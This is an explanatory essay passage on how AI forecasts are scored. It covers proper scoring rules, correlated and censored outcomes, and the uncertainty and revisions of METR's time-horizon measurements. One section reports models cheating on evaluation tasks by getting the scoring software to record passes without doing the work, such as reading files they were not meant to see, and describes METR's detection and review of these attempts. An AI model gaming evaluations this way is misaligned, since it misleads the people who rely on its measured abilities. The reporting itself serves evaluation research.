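where α is the probability left outside the interval, 0.2 in this case. If the outcome is 24 hours, Nora scores 1.3 doublings and Walt 3.8, simply because her interval is narrower. If it is 12 hours, the outcome lies 0.36 doublings below the bottom of Nora's interval, and her score rises to 4.9 while Walt's stays at 3.8.

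### Scoring a probability

Many forecasts are about a yes-or-no event, such as a 70% chance that METR will report at least 16 hours. The oldest of the standard rules for these is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 70% forecast scores 0.09 if METR reports at least 16 hours and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

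The square may look like an arbitrary choice, but leaving it out would encourage people to misstate their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is 70% and we score her by the plain distance between p and y. If she states p, she expects a score of 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p. Her honest answer would give 0.42, but claiming to be certain would give 0.30, so she does best to exaggerate. With the Brier score she expects

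0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21

which is lowest when p is exactly 0.7.

A rule with this property is a *proper scoring rule*. Gneiting and Raftery define it for rewards, where higher is better. If S(P, Q) is the average score of someone who states the distribution P when the outcome really follows Q, the rule is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes Q can't expect to score better by stating anything other than Q. It is *strictly* proper if every other statement has a worse expected score.

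Gneiting and Raftery also use real weather forecasts to show how far an improper rule can mislead. They had 16,015 records of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each with five computer forecasts made 48 hours ahead. Actual errors were about 1.55 times as large as the spread of the five forecasts suggested, so a sensible forecaster would widen that spread. They multiplied the spread by many different factors and scored the results. Under the four proper rules they tested, the best-scoring factor was between 1.6 and 2.4. Under an improper rule that rewards a forecaster for the height of her probability curve at the actual outcome, the best-scoring factor was 0.05, which shrinks the spread to a twentieth of its size.

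Taking the logarithm of that height makes the rule proper. For a yes-or-no event, the *logarithmic score* is

log score = ln(probability given to what happened)

where ln is the natural logarithm, and higher is better. A 70% forecast scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it doesn't. The main practical difference from the Brier score is in how it treats near-certainty. If an event fails to happen, forecasts of 99% and 99.9% get almost the same Brier score, 0.98 and 1.00, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. As Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains, someone who gives 0% to what happens scores minus infinity. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, while Good Judgement Open, another forecasting site, uses the Brier score.

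### Scoring a whole distribution

For a quantity such as the time horizon, the log score uses the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the outcome. For a bell curve with standard deviation σ,

log score = −ln(σ√(2π)) − z²/2

where z is the number of standard deviations between the median and the outcome. If the outcome is 24 hours, z is zero for both Nora and Walt, and they score about −0.23 and −1.32. If it is 12 hours, one doubling lower, z is 2 for Nora but only 0.67 for Walt, and they score about −2.23 and −1.55.

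Nora scored better when the median was right because her range was narrower. Walt's median was equally accurate, but with so wide a distribution his score can never be better than −1.32. Nora scores better if the result is between about 14 and 41 hours. Outside that range, including at one doubling from the median, Walt scores better, and his advantage grows quickly as the error increases. Over many such forecasts, Nora would have the better average if the typical error (the root mean square) were below about 0.79 doublings, and Walt would if it were larger. A proper rule therefore favours the forecaster whose stated uncertainty better fits their actual errors, whether that forecaster is confident or cautious.

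Measuring the curves in hours would change these numbers but not the difference between the two forecasters. Gneiting and Raftery note that a difference in log scores is the logarithm of a Bayes factor, which for fully specified forecasts like these is the likelihood ratio. Nora's lead of 1.10 at 24 hours means that the 24-hour result was e^1.10 ≈ 3 times as probable under her forecast as under Walt's. The 12-hour result was about twice as probable under his forecast as under hers.

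A drawback of the log score is that it gives no credit for being close. It depends only on the curve's height at the outcome, so probability placed just beside the outcome is worth no more than probability placed far away. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) does give credit for closeness:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

F(x) is the probability that the forecaster gave to a result of x or less, y is the outcome, and 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 when x is at or above y and 0 otherwise. In effect, the CRPS is the sum, over every possible threshold x, of the forecaster's Brier score on whether the result will be at or below x. Lower scores are better. If x is in doublings, so is the CRPS, and for a point forecast it equals the absolute error. We can therefore compare Nora and Walt directly with someone who just said "24 hours", whose CRPS would be 0 for a result of 24 hours and 1 for a result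 of 12 hours.

| Outcome | Nora's log score | Walt's log score | Nora's CRPS | Walt's CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | −0.23 | −1.32 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 12 hours | −2.23 | −1.55 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 96 hours | −8.23 | −2.21 | 1.72 | 1.28 |

At 96 hours, Nora's log score is terrible, but her CRPS is only moderately worse than Walt's. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) notes that the CRPS stays finite even when a forecaster gave the outcome zero probability, which some people may find too lenient.

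The choice between these rules can determine which forecaster wins. Suppose Nora and Walt each make five forecasts with the same spreads as before. In four cases the outcome equals their shared median, and in the fifth it is two doublings higher. Walt has the better average log score, −1.50 against −1.83, but Nora has the better average CRPS, 0.44 against 0.54. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and that this is unavoidable. A tournament should therefore announce its scoring rule before anyone knows the results.

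### Skill and the trend

A CRPS of 0.35 doublings means little until we know how hard the question was. Forecasters therefore compare themselves with a *baseline forecast*, a simple rule that somebody with no special knowledge could follow:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average score) / (baseline's average score)

This version works for scores such as the CRPS, where a perfect forecast gets zero. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is as good as the baseline, and a negative number is worse than the baseline. Both averages must cover the same questions, or a forecaster could look skilful by choosing easy ones.

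Weather forecasters usually take their baseline from the historical record. For the maximum temperature in Seattle on 4 July, the baseline might be a smoothed record of that date's highs in past years. A baseline of past values would be far too easy to beat when forecasting the time horizon, because nearly all of them are well below the present one. The growth rate has been fairly stable, so the natural baseline is to continue the trend. Anyone can do this from METR's published chart in a few minutes, and a forecaster who claims special insight into AI should be able to beat it.

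Skill depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Suppose continuing the trend gives a median of 16 hours with a spread of one doubling, and the outcome is 24 hours. The baseline's CRPS is 0.37, so Nora's skill is 0.68 and Walt's only 0.04. Walt's median was exactly right, but his forecast was so wide that it barely beat a baseline whose median was eight hours too low. If the baseline had assumed no change from 5 hours, with the same spread, his skill would have been 0.79. The trend's starting point, doubling time and spread also need to be fixed in advance, because when progress is fast, a trend that doubles every seven months is much easier to beat than one that doubles every four.

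Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores of this kind are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper, so a forecaster may be able to improve her expected skill slightly by misstating her beliefs. For the Brier score, the gain becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, but this field has few independent forecasts.

### Why twenty questions are not twenty tests

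Suppose a survey asks twenty questions about AI at the end of 2026, covering several test scores, the time horizon and the revenue of a few companies. If AI progresses faster than expected, most of the answers will probably be higher than expected. A forecaster who is optimistic about AI in general will then do well on nearly all the questions just by being right about the overall pace of progress.

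Statisticians can estimate how much information such a set contains. If every pair of scores has the same correlation ρ, the average of n scores is as noisy as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5, that is only 1.9. Even with a correlation of 0.2 it is 4.2. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, since at a correlation of 0.5 the number never exceeds 2 however many there are.

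Treating correlated results as independent can make weak evidence look overwhelming. Suppose each of twenty results is 1.5 times as probable under fast progress as under slow progress. If the results are independent given each hypothesis, the combined ratio is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. If all twenty reflect one underlying fact, the ratio is still about 1.5 to 1. A forecaster's average score on correlated results still fairly describes how they did that year, but it tells us much less about how they will do next year.

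Forecasts made in different years, before different turns in the trend, provide much better evidence. Questions on which general optimism gives no advantage also help, such as which of two test scores will rise more. A forecaster can also state how she expects the answers to be correlated. Gneiting and Raftery describe the *energy score*, an extension of the CRPS to several quantities, which would let us score her twenty answers as one joint forecast.

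### Forecasts with a condition

Some forecasters attach a condition, as in "24 hours by December, if there is no slowdown". We score such a forecast only if the condition holds, and can use any of the usual rules. A proper scoring rule remains proper for the conditional probability, because the forecaster's score depends only on cases where the condition holds.

People must be able to check a forecast's condition without looking at the result. If a forecast applies only when there is no "slowdown", and "slowdown" means that the time horizon grew more slowly than expected, then the forecast is void whenever growth falls short and can never count as too high. The condition "if no large AI company pauses training for more than three months" would work if "large" were defined. Even then, a forecaster could use conditions to avoid being judged on most of their predictions.

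A good remedy is to also ask for the probability that the condition will hold. METR's staff did roughly this in the poll that Nikola reported. They gave a 60% chance of a clear answer (the condition) and, if there was one, a 68% chance that the time horizon would be more than 16 hours. If both happened, their log scores would add up to ln 0.60 + ln 0.68 ≈ −0.90, the same as for a single forecast of 41% that both would happen. If there was no clear answer, the 68% would be void, but they would still score ln 0.40 ≈ −0.92 on the condition.

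### Outcomes known only as a lower bound

Sometimes an AI system does so well that the test can show only a minimum, such as "at least 16 hours". Medical researchers often face this problem when a patient is still alive at the end of a study. They know only that the patient survived at least that long, and they call the observation *right-censored*.

It would be wrong to enter the result as exactly 16 hours, since that would favour people who forecast low. It would also be wrong to discard it. For the log score, the solution is to use the probability that the forecaster gave to everything above the bound:

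log score = ln P(time horizon > 16 hours)

Nora gave this an 88% chance and Walt 65%, so they score −0.13 and −0.43. The bound favours Nora by only 1.35 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 for an exact result of 24 hours, because the bound contains less information. Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) prove in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* that this scoring rule is proper.

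Adapting the CRPS takes more care. Rindt and colleagues found that a version already used for medical data was improper, because a forecaster could improve her score by claiming that nothing lay beyond the limit. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by applying the limit to the forecast as well as the outcome. If the test can't distinguish between results above 16 hours, we first merge all the forecaster's probability above 16 hours into one category, then apply the ordinary score. A result of "at least 16 hours" therefore settles a yes-or-no question with a 10-hour threshold but leaves one with a 32-hour threshold open.

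The method assumes that the reason for the limit is unrelated to the result, beyond what we already know. A 16-hour ceiling announced in advance meets this assumption. The scores could be misleading if an evaluator decided case by case whether to publish an exact figure and tended to withhold the figures of the strongest systems.

No scoring rule can recover information that the test didn't measure. If two forecasters assign the same probabilities to outcomes up to 16 hours, a result of "at least 16 hours" will give them the same score, even if one puts most of the remaining probability near 20 hours and the other puts it near 200.

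## How accurately a time horizon can be measured

A scoring rule treats the outcome as known, but the time horizon METR reports for a model is an estimate. Its error depends on which tasks are in the suite, how accurately METR knows how long they take humans, and which curve it fits to the model's results.

### From passes and failures to hours

METR first turns every attempt into a pass or a fail. Some tasks produce a score, such as how fast a program runs, and for these METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. It then fits the S-shaped curve described earlier to each AI system's results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write this curve as

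log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. Each time the task length doubles, it falls by β. In this form, the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes and, since the odds at 80% are 4 to 1 and log 4 ≈ 1.39, the 80% time horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β) minutes.

Suppose a system has α = 4.14 and β = 0.6. Its 50% time horizon is then about 2 hours and its 80% time horizon about 24 minutes. Its predicted chance of success is 65% on one-hour tasks, 35% on four-hour tasks and 14% on 16-hour tasks.

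METR chooses the α and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, and a system that can do one can often do the others. METR therefore gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

To get a 95% interval, METR repeats the calculation thousands of times on resampled data. Each time, it draws task families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task, and any of these may be drawn more than once or not at all. The spread of the estimates shows how much the result depends on the particular tasks in the suite. The interval doesn't account for errors in the human times or in the choice of curve.

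In one test for METR (2026), Alexander Barry edited the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The edit only turned failures into passes, yet the model's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The fitted curve normally puts a strong model's chance of success on very short tasks close to 100%, so a few failures there make the curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, so it reached 50% at a shorter task length.

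Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% time horizons by up to 100%. The choice of tasks mattered even more for Opus 4.6. On the private tasks alone, its time horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes, 40% lower than on the full suite. Almost all of the difference came from a few public machine-learning tasks that it did very well on. (Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks.)

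### Where the human times come from

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts by people, which took 2,529 hours. On the longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. For each task, METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, because they spread out roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. One set of research tasks gave people a fixed eight hours, so METR counts each of those tasks as eight hours long.

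Discarding failed attempts makes some tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have needed longest often gave up. The pay scheme encouraged this by rewarding contractors who guessed quickly or moved on to another task. If METR measured people the same way as AI systems, their 50% time horizon would be about 1.5 hours, even though they had up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low because of the same incentives.

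According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the 228 tasks in the TH1.1 suite had no valid timed human attempt, so METR used an expert's estimate of the time instead. These estimates can be poor. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, by someone who wrote a task for one of METR's collections, points out that METR's data list the easy version of that task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

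Barry estimated the size of these errors from tasks that had several timings, or both a timing and an estimate. About 80% of single timings were within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of four. These errors don't simply average out, because the tasks with the longest listed times will tend to be ones whose times were too high. A model that passes a "20-hour" task may therefore have passed one that really takes 10 hours.

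By METR's rough correction, this could reduce the time horizons of leading models by about 30%, though Barry couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, a difference of 0.65 doublings, or about two and a half months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months.

### From two minutes to half an hour

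METR fits its curve on the assumption that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time the human completion time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

They started from a version of the curve that Barry had already tried, in which every system has its own α but all share the same slope β. It predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's standard method did. They then replaced the straight line with a flexible one:

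log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

Here f is a *spline*, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, that can never fall. The same f applies to all 26 systems, so it shows how human time relates to difficulty for AI in general.

A second model also included a hidden difficulty for each task, which human time predicts only approximately. It allowed for similarity within task families and between repeated attempts at the same task. Repeated attempts had very similar results: systems passed every attempt at a task or failed every one in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected from the shared-slope curve if attempts were independent. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than single attempts at eight different tasks.

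Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and scored its predictions for the fifth, repeating this until every group had been left out once. They used the logarithmic score, the Brier score and two scores that directly measure the accuracy of the 50% and 80% time horizons, each with three ways of weighting the tasks. Both new models had better average scores than the shared-slope version in all 12 comparisons.

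Most of the improvement came from systems with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual systems, the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and for the strongest systems the old and new curves were nearly identical.

The flexible curve was close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task was little harder for AI systems than a 3-minute one. One possible reason is that human time is a poor guide to difficulty for short tasks. In recordings that Kwa and colleagues watched, people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

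Doublings of the time horizon do not all represent equal progress. Going from 2 minutes to 30 minutes is 3.9 doublings, and so is going from 30 minutes to 7.5 hours. The two steps have the same height on METR's chart, but the first requires a much smaller gain in ability. A doubling time fitted mainly to models with horizons between 2 and 30 minutes could therefore make progress look faster than it was.

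Forecasts for the end of 2026 are less affected, because the best models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025. But nobody knows the shape of the curve beyond 30 hours, where the TH1.1 suite ends. Another flat stretch there could make the time horizon rise sharply after a small improvement in AI, and a steep stretch could make it stall while AI kept improving. Anyone forecasting when AI will reach a 167-hour time horizon has to assume that neither happens.

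Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's estimated ability, α, without converting it into minutes. Once rescaled, these values matched METR's published time horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability on these tasks than of the number of minutes a system can handle.

### Whether any scale has equal steps

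The chart also has a problem as a measure of ability. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability is an *interval scale*, one on which each extra unit always means the same increase. A rise of one degree Celsius, for example, is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale. Marks on a school test don't work this way. If you get 6 out of 10 in maths and your friend gets 4, you are probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to conclude that you are 50% better.

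Lewis compares two scales for capability using consecutive Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which have time horizons of 293 and 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to minutes, the step between them was larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. If it is measured in doublings, the same step was only 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2, which had a time horizon of two seconds, and Opus 4.5. Both scales use the same measurements, so we can't use those measurements to determine which scale is right.

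Lewis thinks the exponential growth in the time horizon may have more to do with people than with AI. He suggests that the time a person needs for a task rises exponentially as the task gets harder for them. An adult who remembers the 12-times table can answer a multiplication question far faster than a child who has to work it out. The same adult might need weeks with textbooks to answer a question that a doctoral student in mathematics can answer quickly, but we wouldn't normally say that the student is hundreds of times better at maths. If the time people need does rise this way, steady improvement in AI would produce an exponential rise in the time horizon.

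Lewis also questions the apparent acceleration in 2024. METR's suite combines tasks that take seconds with longer ones, and measured progress sped up at about the point where models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, a constant rate of improvement would look like an acceleration there. He presents this as a possible explanation, and the data also fit a real acceleration.

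I think the objection is strong against statements such as "AI became twice as capable this year", but weaker against a forecast that METR will report a time horizon of at least 16 hours by December, because we can check the published number without knowing how it relates to general capability. The objection matters more when we compare errors. Scoring a miss of one doubling at 5 minutes the same as one at 5 hours is a convention, and on METR's own tasks the two misses represent different amounts of progress.

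### Whether the method produces the trend by itself

*How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, challenges the trend more directly. It claims that steady exponential growth follows "almost tautologically" once METR assumes a logistic curve. To show this, its author used only each model's overall success rate, ignoring which tasks it had passed, and gave every model's curve the same fixed slope. The results still followed the familiar straight line on a logarithmic scale.

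However, the straight line relates time horizons to release dates, and Nguyen and Fithian point out that the fit doesn't use release dates. METR calculates each model's time horizon from that model's results and only then plots it against the model's release date. If we shuffled the release dates, every time horizon would stay the same, but the trend would disappear.

The overall success rate works so well as a substitute because each extra 6 percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon, by Lewis's calculation. The trend is therefore straight only if success rates rise steadily. If they had risen by 12 points in one year, 6 in the next and 3 in the year after, the time horizon would have grown by two doublings, then one, then half of one, and the line would have bent despite the logistic curve.

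Commenters on the post also tried alternatives to the logistic curve. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replaced it with a deliberately crude curve and still found exponential growth. Another commenter estimated success rates only from tasks of similar length, without assuming any overall curve, and got wider intervals but a similar trend. In reply, the post's author moved towards the view that the logistic fit doesn't matter.

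A narrower version of the objection, which Lewis also makes, is right that the exponential shape depends partly on how long the tasks take people. The METR employee explained that the task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so steady gains in the success rate become exponential gains in hours. But the steady gains are a fact about the models, which could have improved unevenly.

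The post's complaint that there were too few tasks is harder to answer. During 2025, the best models had time horizons between one and four hours, and the original suite had only 14 tasks of that length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, but none at the six or so tasks of two to four hours, which were mostly cybersecurity contests. The curve could not fit both results closely, and it put the model's time horizon at 59 minutes. The topics of the tasks were also public, so a company could raise its model's measured time horizon by training on similar problems, even unintentionally.

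### When the tasks run out

The shortage is most serious among the longest tasks. The TH1.1 suite has only a handful of tasks that take 16 hours or more, and none that take over 30. A test reaches *saturation* when its hardest tasks no longer separate the best systems.

Suppose there are five such tasks. A system with a 50% chance of passing each one will pass at least four 19% of the time, and a system with an 80% chance will pass three or fewer 26% of the time. Running more attempts at the same five tasks helps little, because a system usually passes all its attempts at a task or fails them all.

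METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference of 3.6 doublings. That is more than 14 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months, and more than two years if it doubles every seven. The top is also more than twice the length of METR's longest task, so METR got it by extending the curve beyond its data.

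Very different forecasts can all fall within an interval this wide. Suppose the best time horizon was one hour in February 2025, roughly the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and four people forecast what it would be a year later, when Opus 4.6 came out.

| Forecast doubling time | Time horizon after 12 months | Inside 5.3 to 66 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 hours | No |
| 4 months | 8 hours | Yes |
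| 3 months | 16 hours | Yes |
| 2 months | 64 hours | Yes |

The measurement counts against the seven-month forecast, but it can't show which of the other three is right, because it fits any doubling time between about 2 and 5 months.

The growth rate across many models is known more accurately than this example suggests. If METR's tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's time horizon will be too high, but the slope of the trend will change little. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in any single model's time horizon. Errors in the longest tasks can affect the slope more, because they don't affect all models equally. An error in the human completion time for a 20-hour task can change the estimate for Opus 4.6 while hardly affecting the estimate for a model that fails all such tasks.

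The interval also contains all four thresholds (10, 16, 21 and 32 hours) for which Manifold traders gave probabilities for 2026. A market that uses METR's central estimate can still settle each question, but who wins may depend on which long tasks METR happened to include.

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it reported the model's time horizon only as "at least 16 hours" because the suite had too few tasks that the model was likely to fail. More attempts or a better curve could not have fixed this. METR needed longer tasks, and it has since added some that take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

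## What happens when the test changes before the forecast falls due

METR needed longer tasks because AI systems were catching up with the ones it had. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). But changing the tasks also changes the quantity people have been forecasting. During 2026 METR released two new versions of its measure and corrected an error in its calculations. Anyone who made a forecast in late 2025 for the end of 2026 therefore had to decide which version counted.

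### The new suite of January 2026

In late January 2026, METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. Most of the tasks it removed or altered had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or were easy to pass by exploiting the scoring. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only 5 of them and relied on estimates for the rest. METR also switched the software that runs the tests from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed.

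METR re-measured 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 results. The table shows how the 50% time horizon changed for seven of them.

| Model | TH1 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
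| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

Most of the new values lie within the old 95% intervals, so most of the individual changes are unremarkable. However, the values rose for newer models and fell for older ones, which makes the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the suite measures a slightly different trend. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had reused the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

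These differences are large when stated as annual growth. Since 2024, the time horizon has grown about 10-fold a year on TH1 and about 17-fold a year on TH1.1, for largely the same models. A LessWrong post about the update, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, contrasts tenfold growth with roughly threefold growth before 2024 and presents the faster growth as a sign that AGI may be close. The tenfold figure doesn't depend on the new tasks, since TH1 gives it too. But someone who saw the tenfold figure from the old suite and then the seventeenfold figure from the new one could easily conclude that AI progress had sped up in January.

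The revision also made some existing forecasts easier to meet. According to Manifold's question about August 2026, getting from GPT-5's 2.28 hours to 16 hours would take a doubling every 4.5 months. On TH1.1, GPT-5 starts at 3.6 hours, so a doubling every 5.8 months is enough to reach the same threshold.

### A correction in March and new tasks in November

On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps the parameters of a fitted curve from becoming extreme. The correction lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. METR used the same models, tasks and attempts as before and kept the name TH1.1, so a forecast that specifies only "TH1.1" could be scored against either of two estimates for the same model.

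METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 show how this could affect a forecast. In December 2025, METR put the model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In late January, the figure became 5 hours 20 minutes. Lewis, in his critique of capability scales, used 4 hours 53 minutes, which appears to be the figure after the March correction. If someone had forecast that a model released in 2025 would have a time horizon of at least five hours, Opus 4.5 would have failed the test in December, passed it in January and failed it again in March.

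METR's third change came on 20 November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published results that included the TH2 tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Second-hand accounts give a doubling time of about 3.6 months. That is close to the four months Newsroom America gives for the earlier chart, but it implies about tenfold growth over a year rather than eightfold.

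The new tasks differ in kind as well as length. Newsroom America reports that many are more open-ended, and that METR also tested judgement. In one exercise, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. If results like these count towards a time horizon, TH2 measures a broader ability than TH1.1, and a forecaster who had only coding tasks in mind could reasonably object to being judged by TH2.

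### Three time horizons from one set of attempts

In June 2026, METR reported that the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not regard these figures as robust.

An AI system cheats on a task if it gets the scoring software to record a pass without doing the work, for example by finding the answer in a file it was not supposed to read. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating. Several people then review the suspicious attempts and decide whether to change the scores.

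The evaluator can count an attempt that involved cheating as a failure, leave it out or count it as a pass. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluator leaves those attempts out and 80% if they count as passes. The choice can therefore change the estimated time horizon a lot.

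A hypothetical forecast might give a 70% chance that METR will have measured a 50% time horizon of at least 24 hours by 30 June 2026. If Sol's time horizon is 11.3 hours and no other model reaches the threshold, the forecast fails and gets a Brier score of 0.49. If Sol's time horizon is 71 hours, the forecast succeeds and gets 0.09. The same attempts by the same model can therefore make the forecaster look good or bad. The full range of results for Sol spans at least 4.6 doublings, or about 18 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months.

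Counting an attempt as a failure when the model cheated is reasonable because the model has not shown that it can do the task. Leaving the attempt out is also reasonable, because the model might have been able to do the task without cheating. But models may cheat most often on tasks they can't do, in which case the remaining tasks would be too easy. Counting the attempt as a pass is the hardest option to defend if the forecast is about useful work. The two higher figures for Sol are far beyond the longest task in TH1.1, which takes people about 30 hours, so they depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

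### Harnesses and faulty problems on other tests

ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. With a harness that used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its working memory, it scored 99.9%. A forecast that some AI system would score at least 90% in 2026 is wrong by the first score and right by the second.

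Both scores are valid. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, and it is better for comparing models from different companies. The 99.9% is more relevant to someone who wants to know what the model can do with good supporting software. The choice between them affects only forecasts with a threshold between the two scores. When the test came out in March, the best AI system had scored about 0.5%. A forecast then of at least 50% by the end of the year would have succeeded with either harness.

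FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a mathematics test run by Epoch AI, launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, of which the best AI system solved about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a revised version with 43 problems, part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised set. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra later solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

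Suppose someone in July 2025 forecast a score of at least 90% on the original 50 problems, and seven of the problems had wrong answers in the answer key. A system that solved every problem correctly would have scored 43 out of 50, or 86%, so the forecast could not have come true however good AI became. Holding forecasters to the original version of a test is fair only if that version scores answers correctly.

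### How common these changes are

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence on AI progress up to 12 August 2026. The audit covers 62 AI systems and 12 test versions, and lists 144 events. Of these, 62 are model releases and 62 are test results. The other 20 include changes of method, corrections and findings that models had seen the test problems in advance, but nine seem to be other evidence, such as field experiments. That leaves about 11 events across the 12 test versions that could affect how to read a score. The list is one author's selection, not a complete count, but it suggests that forecasters should expect such events.

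The audit also examines how well old results can be converted into new ones. For seven models measured on both TH1 and TH1.1, Costa fitted

log₂(new) = a + b × log₂(old)

If b were 1, the new suite would multiply every time horizon by the same number, and doubling times would not change. Costa found b = 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. One doubling on TH1 thus corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on TH1.1, so a trend that doubles every 7 months on the old suite doubles every 5.8 months on the new one. METR's doubling times since 2023 and since 2024 differ between the suites by similar factors, 1.26 and 1.23. Costa's method treats the old values as exact, which tends to make b too low, so the true change could be somewhat larger.

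Seven models are too few for a precise conversion. Costa calculates that they would reliably show that b differs from 1 only if the difference were about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models. For some tests, even the form of the conversion is unclear. When Costa compared MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the slope was 1.31 using raw percentages but 0.98 using the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer.

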